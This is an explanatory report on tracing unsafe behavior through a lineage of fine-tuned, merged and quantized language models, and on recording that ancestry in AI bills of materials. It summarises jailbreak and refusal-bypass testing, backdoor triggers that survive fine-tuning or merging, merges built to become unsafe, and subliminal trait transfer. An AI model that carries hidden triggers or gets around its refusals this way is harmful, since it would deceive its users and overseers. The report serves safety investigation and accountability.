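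The investigator gives the new prompts to Q, M, B, C and A with identical settings. Siblings, such as other fine-tunes of A or other 4-bit copies of M, are useful for comparison. A person or another model then judges which answers are harmful, without knowing which model wrote them.

The table gives the percentage of prompts that get a harmful answer in five hypothetical cases. For the column "A, refusals bypassed", the investigator supplies the first few words of a compliant reply and checks whether A continues with harmful content.

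| What happened | A | A, refusals bypassed | B | C | M | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inherited the behavior from A | 20 | 22 | 21 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| B's fine-tuning added it | 1 | 2 | 30 | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| B's fine-tuning removed a safeguard | 1 | 60 | 30 | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| B and C interacted in the merge | 1 | 60 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 24 |
| Quantization changed it | 1 | 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

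Suppose model B was fine-tuned from model A and gives harmful answers that A refuses to give. The fine-tuning may have added a behavior or removed a safeguard, and an ordinary test can't distinguish the two. Testers can distinguish them by bypassing A's refusals. If A then produces the harmful answers, B's fine-tuning only made them easier to get. If it doesn't, B probably learned something new. Real results are often less clear, because several steps can each contribute to a behavior.

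### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose A gives harmful answers to 5% of all prompts of this kind and B to 10%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the investigator needs about this many prompts for each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

With 100 prompts, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 27%. The family requires five comparisons (A with B, A with C, B with M, C with M, and M with Q), and each could produce a false alarm. Dividing the 5% significance level among them raises the number of prompts required to about 640.

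Comparing two models usually takes fewer prompts if both are given the same ones. McNemar's test ignores the prompts on which the two models get the same label and checks whether one model shows the behavior more often on the rest. If the labels differ on 10% of prompts, about 310 prompts are enough to tell a 5% rate from a 10% rate. In one of Kaya's tests, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around refusals), and its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. Only the original complied on 54 prompts, and only the copy complied on 13. If the two were equally compliant, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million times.

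A change on a single prompt is weak evidence. Kaya also tested 8-bit copies, which are nearly identical to the originals. The label changed on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, even though the overall rates did not change significantly. So an investigator who finds one request that M refuses and Q answers has not shown that quantization had any effect.

Judging errors can also distort the size of a difference. When Kaya supplied the start of a harmful reply, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued it more often than the original did, by 6.2 points according to an automated judge and by 19.4 points according to Kaya's own labels, with a wide confidence interval of 6.0 to 33.4 for the latter. Many replies hit a length limit just as they began to comply, and the judge tended to count these as harmless.

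To conclude that Q inherited M's behavior, an investigator should show that any difference between the two models' behavior is small. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, since the test may have been too small to detect one. Kaya treated two models as equivalent only if the entire 90% confidence interval for the difference was within 5 points of zero.

### Measured changes in published models

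Chen and colleagues measured three risks in popular Hugging Face models and their direct parents: hallucination (producing statements that a source text doesn't support), jailbreaks, and prompt injection (using instructions planted in a text to divert the model from its task). The table shows the median change from parent to derived model on a scale from 0 to 1, with the reported range in parentheses.

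| Type of fine-tuning | Pairs | Hallucination | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, supervised | 19 | −0.06 (−0.21 to 0.07) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.36) | +0.22 (0.16 to 0.36) |
| Adapter | 16 | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.00) | −0.04 (−0.09 to 0.01) | 0.00 (−0.08 to 0.03) |
| Other or unclear | 40 | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.11 |

The clearest result is that full fine-tuning made models more vulnerable to prompt injection. Adapters had little effect, apart from some outliers in prompt injection. But the groups are small, and the models differ in their training data as well as in the type of fine-tuning, so the adapters may have done better for other reasons.

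Some of the paper's summary claims don't match these results. The paper says full fine-tuning often increases jailbreak risk, but the median change was slightly negative and the detailed analysis found no consistent pattern. The introduction says quantization tends to increase jailbreaks, especially at 2 bits, but the detailed results show a sudden drop at 2 bits, mainly in two very small models. Rounding may have damaged these models so badly that they could no longer give a usable harmful answer. This comparison covered only four model families.

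The hallucination results are also hard to interpret because the printed formula counts faithful passages, but the text says a higher score means more hallucination. If Chen and colleagues used the formula as printed, the −0.06 for full fine-tunes would mean that hallucination increased.

The finding that a merge's risks are rarely close to its parents' average comes from eight merges, which tended to match either their best or their worst parent. For example, two merges hallucinated about as little as their best parent, and another hallucinated about as much as its worst. Eight merges, one of them unnamed in the paper, are too few to predict which parent M will resemble.

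Nearly all these measurements cover a single hop. Chen and colleagues checked six longer chains and reported that the same patterns held in most. Q is three hops from A, so small changes could have accumulated.

### Safeguards lost in harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even if the training data contain nothing harmful. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tunes of eight chat models using harmless data and tested each on 288 harmful requests (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*). The compliance rate rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the fine-tunes.

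Whether fine-tuning weakened refusals depended heavily on the type of data. Training on ordinary instructions weakened them in 54 of 63 adapters for the seven main models, while training on math problems or medical exam questions mostly did not. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank. It still refused after training on math problems, but after training on 1,600 examples of ordinary instructions, it began to list the steps.

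These results make the figures for adapters less reassuring. The original Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests. Adapters trained on ordinary instructions raised this to between 34% and 59%, and full fine-tuning on the same datasets raised it to between 54% and 84%. Full fine-tuning did more damage, as the prompt-injection results would suggest, but an investigator can't rule out a step in Q's history just because it used an adapter.

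Cao and colleagues also checked whether the fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal signals and applied it, unchanged, to the fine-tunes. It separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly in all 138, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. The signals had changed mainly just before the answer begins. These results fit a removed safeguard better than a lost ability to recognize harm, although the models may not use the signals that the classifier reads.

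Chance also affects how a fine-tuned model behaves. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning with different random seeds, compliance rates differed by a median of 5 points and a maximum of 26. An investigator who retrains B from its published data may therefore get a model that behaves quite differently from B, and so needs to test B's actual file.

Developers can easily miss this kind of damage. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.2-3B fine-tuned on 8,000 conversations between doctors and patients. Its score on a medical exam barely changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Developers can also miss problems if they only count refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini still refused most harmful requests but produced a death threat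 in response to one it didn't refuse.

The choice of test can reverse the conclusion. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe responses to high-risk medical questions 1.6% of the time, compared with 61.2% for its UltraMedical fine-tune and only 4.8% for another medical fine-tune of the same Llama model. Yet *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that UltraMedical was consistently safer than its parent when asked to control a health-care robot. Prompts that resemble the incident are therefore a better test than a general safety score.

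### What quantization can change

The stranger who made Q added no training data, but rounding M's weights could still have affected Q's refusals. Kaya found that rounding to 4 bits changed two models in opposite directions. Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts but also refused more harmless requests that resembled them. Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to continue a harmful reply that Kaya had started for it.

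To find out why, Kaya altered the original weights by the same amount in other ways. Shuffled or random errors had an average effect close to zero, but reversing the real rounding errors reversed the direction of the effect, so the pattern of rounding mattered as well as the amount. Another popular 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, didn't significantly change the behavior of either model. Kaya tested only models with 3 to 4 billion weights, but the results justify testing Q directly instead of relying on another 4-bit copy of M.

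Quantization can also bring back a behavior that a developer has removed. Perplexity, a US company that runs an AI search service, released R1-1776-70B as a "decensored" reasoning model. According to *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), an 8-bit copy refused to discuss ten groups of politically sensitive topics, while the full-precision version refused none. Perplexity's own online service was running the 8-bit version, but the company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

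The refusals were more likely inherited than added by quantization, because a related DeepSeek model refused the same kinds of topics. Perplexity's fine-tuning had probably suppressed the behavior without fully removing it. Comparing only the two Perplexity versions would make quantization look like the cause.

### Parents that appear safe

A parent model can pass a safety test and still be the source of a merged model's unsafe behavior. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 120 merges made from three chat models. On a fixed list of harmful prompts, the original Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers at similar rates, 20% and 17%, and merges that added math skills appeared even safer. But when the researchers put the prompts into well-known jailbreak templates, the Qwen merges failed 66% to 76% of the time and the Llama merges 22% to 24%.

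The merges probably inherited much of this weakness. In a smaller test, an automated attack that searched for effective wording raised the original Qwen's failure rate from 24% to 48%, but Llama's only from 20% to 22%. An investigator who tested the original Qwen with fixed prompts but tested its merge with jailbreaks would wrongly blame the merge. The choice among four merging methods hardly mattered, but merging in a model that didn't refuse requests raised the rate of harmful answers to fixed prompts to as much as 61% for Qwen and 54% for Llama.

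Sometimes the problem arises in the merge. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that someone can build models that refuse harmful requests when tested separately but produce an unsafe model when merged. M could therefore fail even if B and C both passed every test.

#### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) explains that a tester can't learn the phrase from ordinary behavior and would have to guess it. A clean result for A or B therefore applies only to the kinds of input tested.

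Backdoors can survive later changes to a model. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), they still worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which used a different kind of trigger and an unrelated task, the rate fell to about 40%. The effects of merging are also hard to predict. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which backdoors survived a merge or appeared only after one. *BadJudge* (2025) describes how a merge can weaken a backdoor if the affected parent makes up a small enough share of the merged model.

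The investigator should keep the full text of the incident, including the system prompt and any documents the model was reading, because the trigger could be anywhere in it. Running that text unchanged on M, B, C and A gives the best chance of finding where the behavior began.

#### Tendencies that appear only after fine-tuning

A parent can also influence a behavior that it doesn't yet show. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure of that bias, which runs from −1 to 1, the pretrained models OLMo-7B and T5-11B scored close to zero. After fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50.

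Both changes would count as added in a simple comparison of parent and child. To look for a deeper cause, Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the other's dataset, with three random seeds per combination. Across all the biases, models with the same pretrained parent resembled each other more than models with the same fine-tuning data did. Differences between seeds were comparatively small.

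So a behavior that first appears in B may not come from B's data alone. If the dataset is available, an investigator could fine-tune an unrelated model on it and see whether the same behavior emerges. This can separate the effect of B's data from a tendency already present in A, but it takes much more compute than testing existing models, and results for cognitive biases may not apply to dangerous answers.

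### Traits passed through generated data

If another model, T, wrote B's training data, B may have picked up the behavior from T. Sometimes the data show this clearly, but a trait can also pass through text that seems unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeats the standard experiment, in which researchers tell a teacher model to love cats and have it write sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers and train a student model on the rest. After training on 25,800 sequences, a student with the smallest possible adapter named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

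*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had concluded that the effect was a quirk of adapters, of which LoRA is the most common kind, after finding that it was strongest in medium-sized adapters and disappeared with full fine-tuning. But when Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter size, the smallest adapters acquired the preference most strongly. Penalties that kept the weights close to their starting values also strengthened the effect, so it isn't specific to adapters. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that full fine-tuning could transfer a preference too, at least in the small model Pythia-160M.

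#### Whether teacher and student need a common root

The first researchers to report subliminal learning found that it worked only when the teacher and student shared a base model. Tang and colleagues tested this by varying what the two had in common, mostly with small Pythia models. For each combination, they counted the training runs in which the student preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than every comparison student trained on neutral data did.

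| What teacher and student had in common | Runs above every comparison student | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures, Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

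A shared root makes transfer much more likely and usually much stronger, but transfer can happen without one. The medians leave out unsuccessful runs, so the typical effect between unrelated models was even smaller than the table suggests. Rare exceptions included an increase of 61.1 points between models with different starting weights and data order.

The effect extends beyond favorite animals to skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters passed some of that skill to a student through text about other subjects. The student, which came from the same base model, reached 59.8% accuracy in the best setup, compared with 26.6% for a control student. A student from NVIDIA's Nemotron family gained almost nothing, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for its control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a likely explanation. Telling a model to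 prefer something shifts its internal signals in a particular direction, and parts of that direction affect unrelated text in ways specific to that model.

Given these results, T's ancestry matters. If T is another fine-tune of A, it could have passed a trait to B through text that looks harmless. If T comes from a different root, hidden transfer is less likely, and the investigator should look first for examples of the behavior in the training data.

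A few examples that openly show a behavior can be enough to pass it to a student model. *R1dacted* (2025) studied DeepSeek's R1, which censors many questions about Chinese politics. In its experiment, a student trained on 1,000 ordinary examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan censored 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan. DeepSeek's own distilled models censored at most 0.30% of 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, presumably because DeepSeek's training data contained few censored answers. But this result depends on the test. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* used a different method and found that the distilled model with 70 billion weights refused a wide range of politically sensitive topics.

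Acquired traits can also depend on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The system prompt used in training called the student ChatGPT. When tested with that prompt, the student mentioned a wolf in 97.9% of its answers about its favorite animal, compared with only 0.9% under Qwen's default system prompt. An investigator who tests B with the wrong system prompt could easily miss the behavior.

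### When a parent is missing

All these comparisons depend on having the models to test. Suppose B's developer has deleted B, as happens to many parent models. Of the remaining models, A and C each give harmful answers to 1% of prompts, and M does so for 24%. The behavior could have come from B's fine-tuning or from an interaction between B and C in the merge. Testing more prompts would make the percentages more precise but couldn't show which explanation is correct.

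Checks that compare weights fail for the same reason. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed a small model's weights. The language model flagged 40 of 47 full fine-tunes with backdoors, but none of the adapters. An investigator would need B's weights to produce such a summary for M, and both A's and B's weights to produce one for B.

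When a model is missing, other models can sometimes provide the evidence. If another direct descendant of B shows the behavior and A doesn't, B is a likely source, especially if several independent descendants show it too. Somebody may have kept a quantized copy of B, although rounding could have changed its refusals. If M is the missing model and its merge recipe survives, the investigator can rebuild it from B and C. Without any of these, the investigator can conclude only that the behavior appeared somewhere between A and M.

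If B's developer has replaced B's weights since the merge, the version that M's creator copied may have had the behavior even if tests of the current version don't find it.

### Cause and blame

Even a clear causal finding doesn't settle who is to blame. If Q inherited a flaw from A, A's developer may have described it prominently and advised others to add a filter, and B's developer may have ignored the warning and released B without testing it. B's developer then made the more obvious mistake, even though the behavior came from A. Alternatively, A's developer may have known about the flaw and hidden it, while B's developer tested carefully and had no realistic way to find it.

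*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that downstream developers can increase risks unintentionally and may know too little about the parent model to recognize them. The parent model's developer, in turn, can't predict every modification. The paper suggests that regulators could require some downstream developers to test modified models for dangerous new capabilities and report incidents, but it warns that these duties could burden small developers.

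Fine-tuning a model on ordinary instructions can weaken its refusals even if the developer doesn't intend it. This risk is now well known, and comparing the new model with its parent on a few hundred harmful requests would often reveal the change. It is reasonable to expect this comparison from a company that offers the model to the public, but less reasonable to expect a full set of safety tests from every hobbyist. Practitioners interviewed by Chen and colleagues considered thorough testing too expensive for most people who build on other models.

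The Perplexity case shows that a company can be at fault for a behavior that originated elsewhere. The refusals probably originated with DeepSeek, and quantization made them reappear. But Perplexity evaluated the full-precision model and then deployed the 8-bit version, so it was responsible for not testing the version people used.

Blame can also depend on what people do after discovering a flaw. If A's developer finds a backdoor in A, it can at least warn people who built on A. Cisco notes that organizations would then need to know which of their models descend from the affected one in order to review them.

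If Q and M behave alike, the stranger who made Q probably didn't cause the dangerous answers. But by leaving out M's name, the stranger made it harder for Q's users to find any warning on M's page, and for anyone who discovered the flaw in M to find Q.

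## Writing the ancestry into a bill of materials

What an investigator learns about Q's origins helps others only if they can find it, preferably with software. Software companies already keep such records as software bills of materials (SBOMs), and several groups have extended the SBOM to models and datasets, creating the AI bill of materials (AIBOM). An AIBOM can record most of the facts about Q, but some habits that work well with ordinary SBOMs can mislead people who apply them to models.

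### What an SBOM does for ordinary software

Suppose a company sells forty web applications, and eleven of them contain version 2.4.1 of a date-handling library. Each of the eleven has a software bill of materials (SBOM) that lists the library with an identifier such as `pkg:npm/date-library@2.4.1`. This is a package URL, or purl, a standard identifier that combines a component's source, name and version. The SBOM also records which components need which others, so it might show that one application contains the library only because its calendar widget needs it. When somebody announces a flaw in version 2.4.1, the security team searches all forty SBOMs, finds the eleven affected applications and updates the library to version 2.4.2 in each.

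The current baseline for these records is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with 17 international partners on 29 July 2026. Under this guidance, an SBOM should list each component's producer, name, version, identifiers, license, file hash and dependencies, and its author should state whether any missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld. The guidance creates no new legal requirements.

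CISA also wants an SBOM to list every component, including the dependencies of dependencies. People should then be able to conclude that a flaw doesn't affect them if their SBOM doesn't list the flawed component.

Exact identification also works well for models. Every saved state of a Hugging Face repository has a unique commit hash. CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, the manual for one of the two main SBOM formats, puts this hash in both the purl and the version field. Its example for Qwen-7B begins `pkg:huggingface/Qwen/Qwen-7B@ef3c5c9`. Recording a parent this way specifies its exact revision, which the hub's own base_model field can't do. The guide also allows a tag or branch name as the version, but a commit hash is safer because a repository's owner can move tags and branches to different files.

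Dependency links fit model ancestry less well. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another one needs to operate. M runs without B, so on a strict reading, M's SBOM could omit B. In a footnote, CISA advises treating code copied from another project as a dependency, because this makes flaws easier to manage. Merging B into M is more like copying code than importing a library, so the same advice ought to apply. But CISA doesn't extend it to weights, and its guidance leaves out AI-specific elements.

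The conclusion that an unlisted component can't cause a problem doesn't carry over to models, because it depends on complete lists, and many popular models with no declared parent turn out to have one. A security team would be wrong to declare Q safe just because Q's record doesn't mention B.

### The fields for ancestry in CycloneDX and SPDX

CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, and the standards body Ecma has adopted it. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation. SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, added sets of fields for models and datasets. The table compares CycloneDX 1.7 with SPDX 3.0.

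| Fact to record | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | `pedigree.ancestors` | `descendantOf` relationship |
| Operation | No dedicated field; `formulation` or free text | No dedicated field; `informationAboutTraining` |
| Revision | Commit hash in `purl` and `version` | `packageVersion` |
| File hash | `hashes` | `verifiedUsing` |
| Dataset | `datasets` in the model card section | Dataset profile, with a `trainedOn` relationship |
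| License | `licenses` | `hasDeclaredLicense`, `hasConcludedLicense` |
| Known risk | `vulnerabilities`, or considerations in the model card section | `safetyRiskAssessment`, `knownBias`, `limitation` |

SPDX has two license fields. The declared license is the one the uploader chose, and the concluded license is the one the record's author believes applies after looking into it. If the stranger labeled Q "MIT", the record can list MIT as the declared license and include A's restrictions in the concluded license.

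#### A merge with two parents

Both formats can record two parents for M. In CycloneDX, `ancestors` is a list, so it can contain B and C. In SPDX, a single `descendantOf` relationship can link M to both.

Neither link shows that M is a merge. HexDocs' *SBoM.CycloneDX.V17.Pedigree*, the reference for a software library that implements the format, lists six pedigree fields: ancestors, descendants, variants, commits, patches and notes. None is specifically for the operation that produced the model. CycloneDX describes ancestors as components from which another is derived, without limiting them to direct parents. A plain list of B and C could therefore mean that someone merged them to make M, or that C is M's parent and B its grandparent. The record's author can avoid this ambiguity by nesting the entries, since each ancestor is a full component and can have its own pedigree.

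The pedigree fields suit modified source code better than model weights. The example in CycloneDX's *Pedigree* is a software library with a list of patches, each showing which lines changed and which defect the change fixed. Fine-tuning makes too many small changes for anyone to read or match to particular defects.

CycloneDX's `formulation` section is a more suitable place to record the merge operation. According to Ecma's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025), this section can describe a model's training as workflows, tasks and steps. M's creator could use it to record a merge step with B and C as inputs and M as the output. This takes more work than filling in a parent's name, and two creators might describe the same merge differently.

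SPDX may get closer with version 3.1. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2026) describes how volunteers developed the AI fields, and lists ways to track fine-tuning lineage and other adaptations among the planned additions.

### What the G7 agencies ask for

The formats offer fields but leave open which ones people should fill in. The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries addressed this in *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which they published on 12 May 2026. (The French agency's announcement, ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), is from the following day. An earlier paper with a similar title, BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), only outlined the idea.)

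The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) lists 50 elements in seven groups, covering the record itself, the whole AI system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. These elements supplement an ordinary SBOM.

CISA and its G7 partners list model lineage under "Model description" in their minimum elements, together with capabilities and limitations, rather than as a separate element. Their examples of lineage are a predecessor used for fine-tuning or distillation and any known derived models. A sentence such as "fine-tuned from a Llama model" would arguably be enough. The agencies don't mention merging or quantization there, although they say their examples aren't exhaustive. Commentators have made the request for ancestry sound firmer than it is. For example, Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) names model lineage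 among the document's AI-specific elements.

Other elements help more. The relationship element covers a component that is "largely derived" from another, which fits M and B better than CISA's later definition does. The producer element can include every company that trained or fine-tuned the model. The agencies also ask for a link to the license and a hash of the weights or another model file. A separate entry with these details for each ancestor would make a good lineage record, but the agencies don't explicitly ask for that.

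The agencies write that the document's elements are "not mandatory" and don't create requirements, standards or legislation, though they note that some countries' laws may already require some of the same information. *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which requires technical documentation of components, training data and their origins, but not an AIBOM.

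### A short record for M and Q

The stranger who uploaded Q doesn't have to write its record. CISA distinguishes the author of an SBOM from the producer of the component, so an investigator or a company that uses Q can write one. In CycloneDX, the main part might look like this, with capitals in place of real codes:

```
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": { "component": {
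    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "bom-ref": "model-q",
    "name": "stranger/Q",
    "purl": "pkg:huggingface/stranger/Q@COMMIT-Q",
    "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "HASH-Q" }],
    "licenses": [
      { "license": { "id": "MIT",
                     "acknowledgement": "declared" } },
      { "license": { "name": "License of A",
                     "acknowledgement": "concluded" } }
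    ],
    "pedigree": {
      "notes": "4-bit copy of M. Parent found from weights.",
      "ancestors": [{
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "developer-m/M",
        "purl": "pkg:huggingface/developer-m/M@COMMIT-M",
        "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "HASH-M" }],
        "pedigree": {
          "notes": "Linear merge, 0.6 of B and 0.4 of C.",
          "ancestors": [
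            { "type": "machine-learning-model",
              "name": "developer-b/B",
              "purl": "pkg:huggingface/developer-b/B@COMMIT-B" },
            { "type": "machine-learning-model",
              "name": "developer-c/C",
              "purl": "pkg:huggingface/developer-c/C@COMMIT-C" }
          ]
        }
      }]
    }
  } },
  "compositions": [
    { "aggregate": "incomplete", "assemblies": ["model-q"] }
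  ]
}
```

A complete record would also include hashes for B and C, an entry for A inside each of them, and the datasets. The `compositions` entry marks the list as incomplete. CycloneDX defines `compositions` for components and dependencies and doesn't specifically mention ancestry, so it would be sensible to repeat in the notes that the list is incomplete.

Some important facts have no standard field:

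- **Mixture weights.** The 0.6 and 0.4 are in a free-text note, where a person can read them but most programs can't. CycloneDX also allows custom properties, but another organization's software wouldn't know what they meant.
- **Inherited test results.** Both formats can store a model's test scores. Neither has a standard way to show that somebody measured a score on M and assumed it for Q. If the record's author copies M's safety results into Q's entry, they will look like tests of Q, even though rounding can change a model's refusals.
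- **Confidence in the parent.** A parent that the uploader declared looks the same as one inferred from similar weights. CycloneDX 1.7 partly addresses this with `citations`, which record the person, organization or tool that supplied a particular piece of information. But a citation doesn't express how strong the evidence is.

If the investigator can connect Q to the family but not to M in particular, the `variants` field is a better choice than `ancestors`, because CycloneDX provides `variants` for related components whose exact relation may be unknown.

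### Records that a program fills in

Few people will write such a record by hand. OWASP's AIBOM generator takes the name of a model on Hugging Face and fills in a CycloneDX record from the hub's metadata and the model card. This saves typing but copies the hub's gaps. Q's page lists no parent, so the generated record would list no ancestors. If the stranger chose "MIT" from the menu, the record would give MIT as the license.

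The hub's metadata also doesn't include the parent's revision. A generator could look up the parent's current commit, but this would give a precise but wrong answer if the developer had updated the parent after someone copied it. Entering "unknown" would be better.

Rajbahadur and colleagues report a test of automation at a large multinational software company between June and September 2024. Programs that collected data from websites and services such as Hugging Face filled 40% of the SPDX fields for models from other developers. The report doesn't break this figure down by field or measure how many entries were correct, so it shows how much work automation can save but not how well it records ancestry.

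A generated record is therefore a draft. Before relying on it, a company should at least mark empty parent fields as unknown and, for important models, compare the weights with those of likely parents.

### What a signature establishes

A record also needs protection against changes. The usual method starts with a cryptographic hash, a kind of checksum that is very hard to forge. For example, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. If someone downloads M and its hash matches the one in the record, they have the exact file the record describes.

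This doesn't show who wrote the record, since an attacker who replaced M could also replace the hash. A digital signature solves that problem. The author signs the record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the signature and that the record hasn't changed since. An attestation is a signed statement about how a file was made or what it contains.

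The statement can still be false. If the stranger signed a record that said "trained from scratch", the signature would be valid, because it would show only that the holder of the stranger's key made the claim and that the claim hadn't changed. If the account were anonymous, the signature wouldn't reveal the person's name. CISA likewise treats an SBOM's accuracy and completeness as separate from its signature, and recommends other methods, such as analyzing the software itself, to find components the author left out.

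Hashes can't establish descent either. M and Q have completely different hashes although one is a rounded copy of the other, and a hash of B in M's record shows only which file M's creator claims to have used. But merges and standard quantizations are repeatable, so if M's record includes the hashes of B and C, the full recipe and the software version, anyone with the files can repeat the merge and check the claim. This rarely works for fine-tuning, because the training data may be private and small differences between computers can change the result, so readers have to rely on the signer's honesty or on a comparison of the weights.

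Signatures are still useful for accountability. A developer who signs a false statement about a model's parents can't easily deny having made it. A signature also protects an honest developer from blame for a file that somebody else altered.

### Passing statements along a chain

In a long chain, each developer knows only part of the history. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues propose a system that links many small signed statements, so no one person has to write the whole record. Each dataset, piece of training code, configuration file and set of weights has its own signed and versioned entry. An entry for trained weights contains the hashes of the data and code that produced them, so software can trace a finished system back to its sources.

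A bill of materials that records ancestry lets people trace a problem found later to products whose makers have never heard of the component at fault. If a security researcher reports a flaw in training code, software can follow the links to every set of weights the code produced and every deployed system that uses those weights. If somebody secretly replaces a dataset, its hash will no longer match the signed entry.

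Safronov and colleagues compare TAIBOM with model cards, SPDX and CycloneDX on four tasks and conclude that only TAIBOM provides verifiable links between all the parts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CycloneDX. They write that it lacks explicit workflows, but the 1.7 standard includes them, along with signed declarations. TAIBOM's real advantage is that signatures and hash links are part of its basic design, while CycloneDX makes them optional and, as Ecma notes, doesn't define a way to enforce accuracy or completeness. The comparison also lists features instead of measuring how well either system works in practice.

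TAIBOM fits models trained from data better than it fits merges. The published design has separate classes for datasets, code and weights, but none for a parent model. Because it treats weights as a kind of data, M's creator could presumably enter B and C as inputs, but other software would need to support that convention.

Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that "trusted" doesn't mean "secure". The chain depends on honest data providers and on signing keys that nobody has stolen. The published system also has no procedure for recalls, which they leave for future work. If B's developer signs a statement about B and later finds a backdoor, somebody has to withdraw the statement and warn everyone whose records rely on it.

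### Adoption and its obstacles

Neither Rajbahadur and colleagues nor Friedman and Leiserson report how many organizations keep AIBOMs. Friedman and Leiserson call practical use "nascent". They note that several companies sell AIBOM services, at least two open-source projects make AIBOM tools, and more than one major contractor claims to keep AIBOMs internally.

The history of the SPDX fields helps explain the slow start. By May 2024, the working group had held 82 meetings with 92 participants. It kept 36 of the 103 fields it considered, because practitioners objected to early drafts that asked for every detail when most organizations didn't have the information. Rajbahadur and colleagues warn that a full AIBOM for a self-driving car could take up several gigabytes, making it impractical to maintain.

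They also interviewed ten practitioners from outside the working group. One health-care executive called traceability "a general mystery across the industry", and an engineer at a startup said documentation was usually a low priority there and that this caused a lot of pain later. Missing fields in a standard are only part of the problem, since many developers never write the information down.

The evidence that the SPDX fields are adequate is encouraging, but most of it comes from people who helped create them. Rajbahadur and colleagues found that the fields could represent 13 of the 14 kinds of information needed for registration under the EU's AI Act, and all 46 requirements they extracted from eight studies. At the multinational company, the fields covered everything on the internal ethics and legal checklists. But the researchers acknowledge that some of the good matches with medical-device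 rules rely on free-text fields, which are hard for software to use. A standard can therefore include a field for how a model was made without helping anyone search for every descendant of B.

Friedman and Leiserson see the lack of an agreed minimum as the main obstacle. Friedman led much of the US government's work on SBOMs, so his support for the approach is unsurprising. They argue that the G7 list can't serve as that minimum because it isn't mandatory and some of its elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for organizations to fill in consistently. They also criticize the G7 agencies for developing the list without broad participation from outside government. Without a shared minimum, customers don't know what to ask for, and suppliers may have to produce a different record for each customer.

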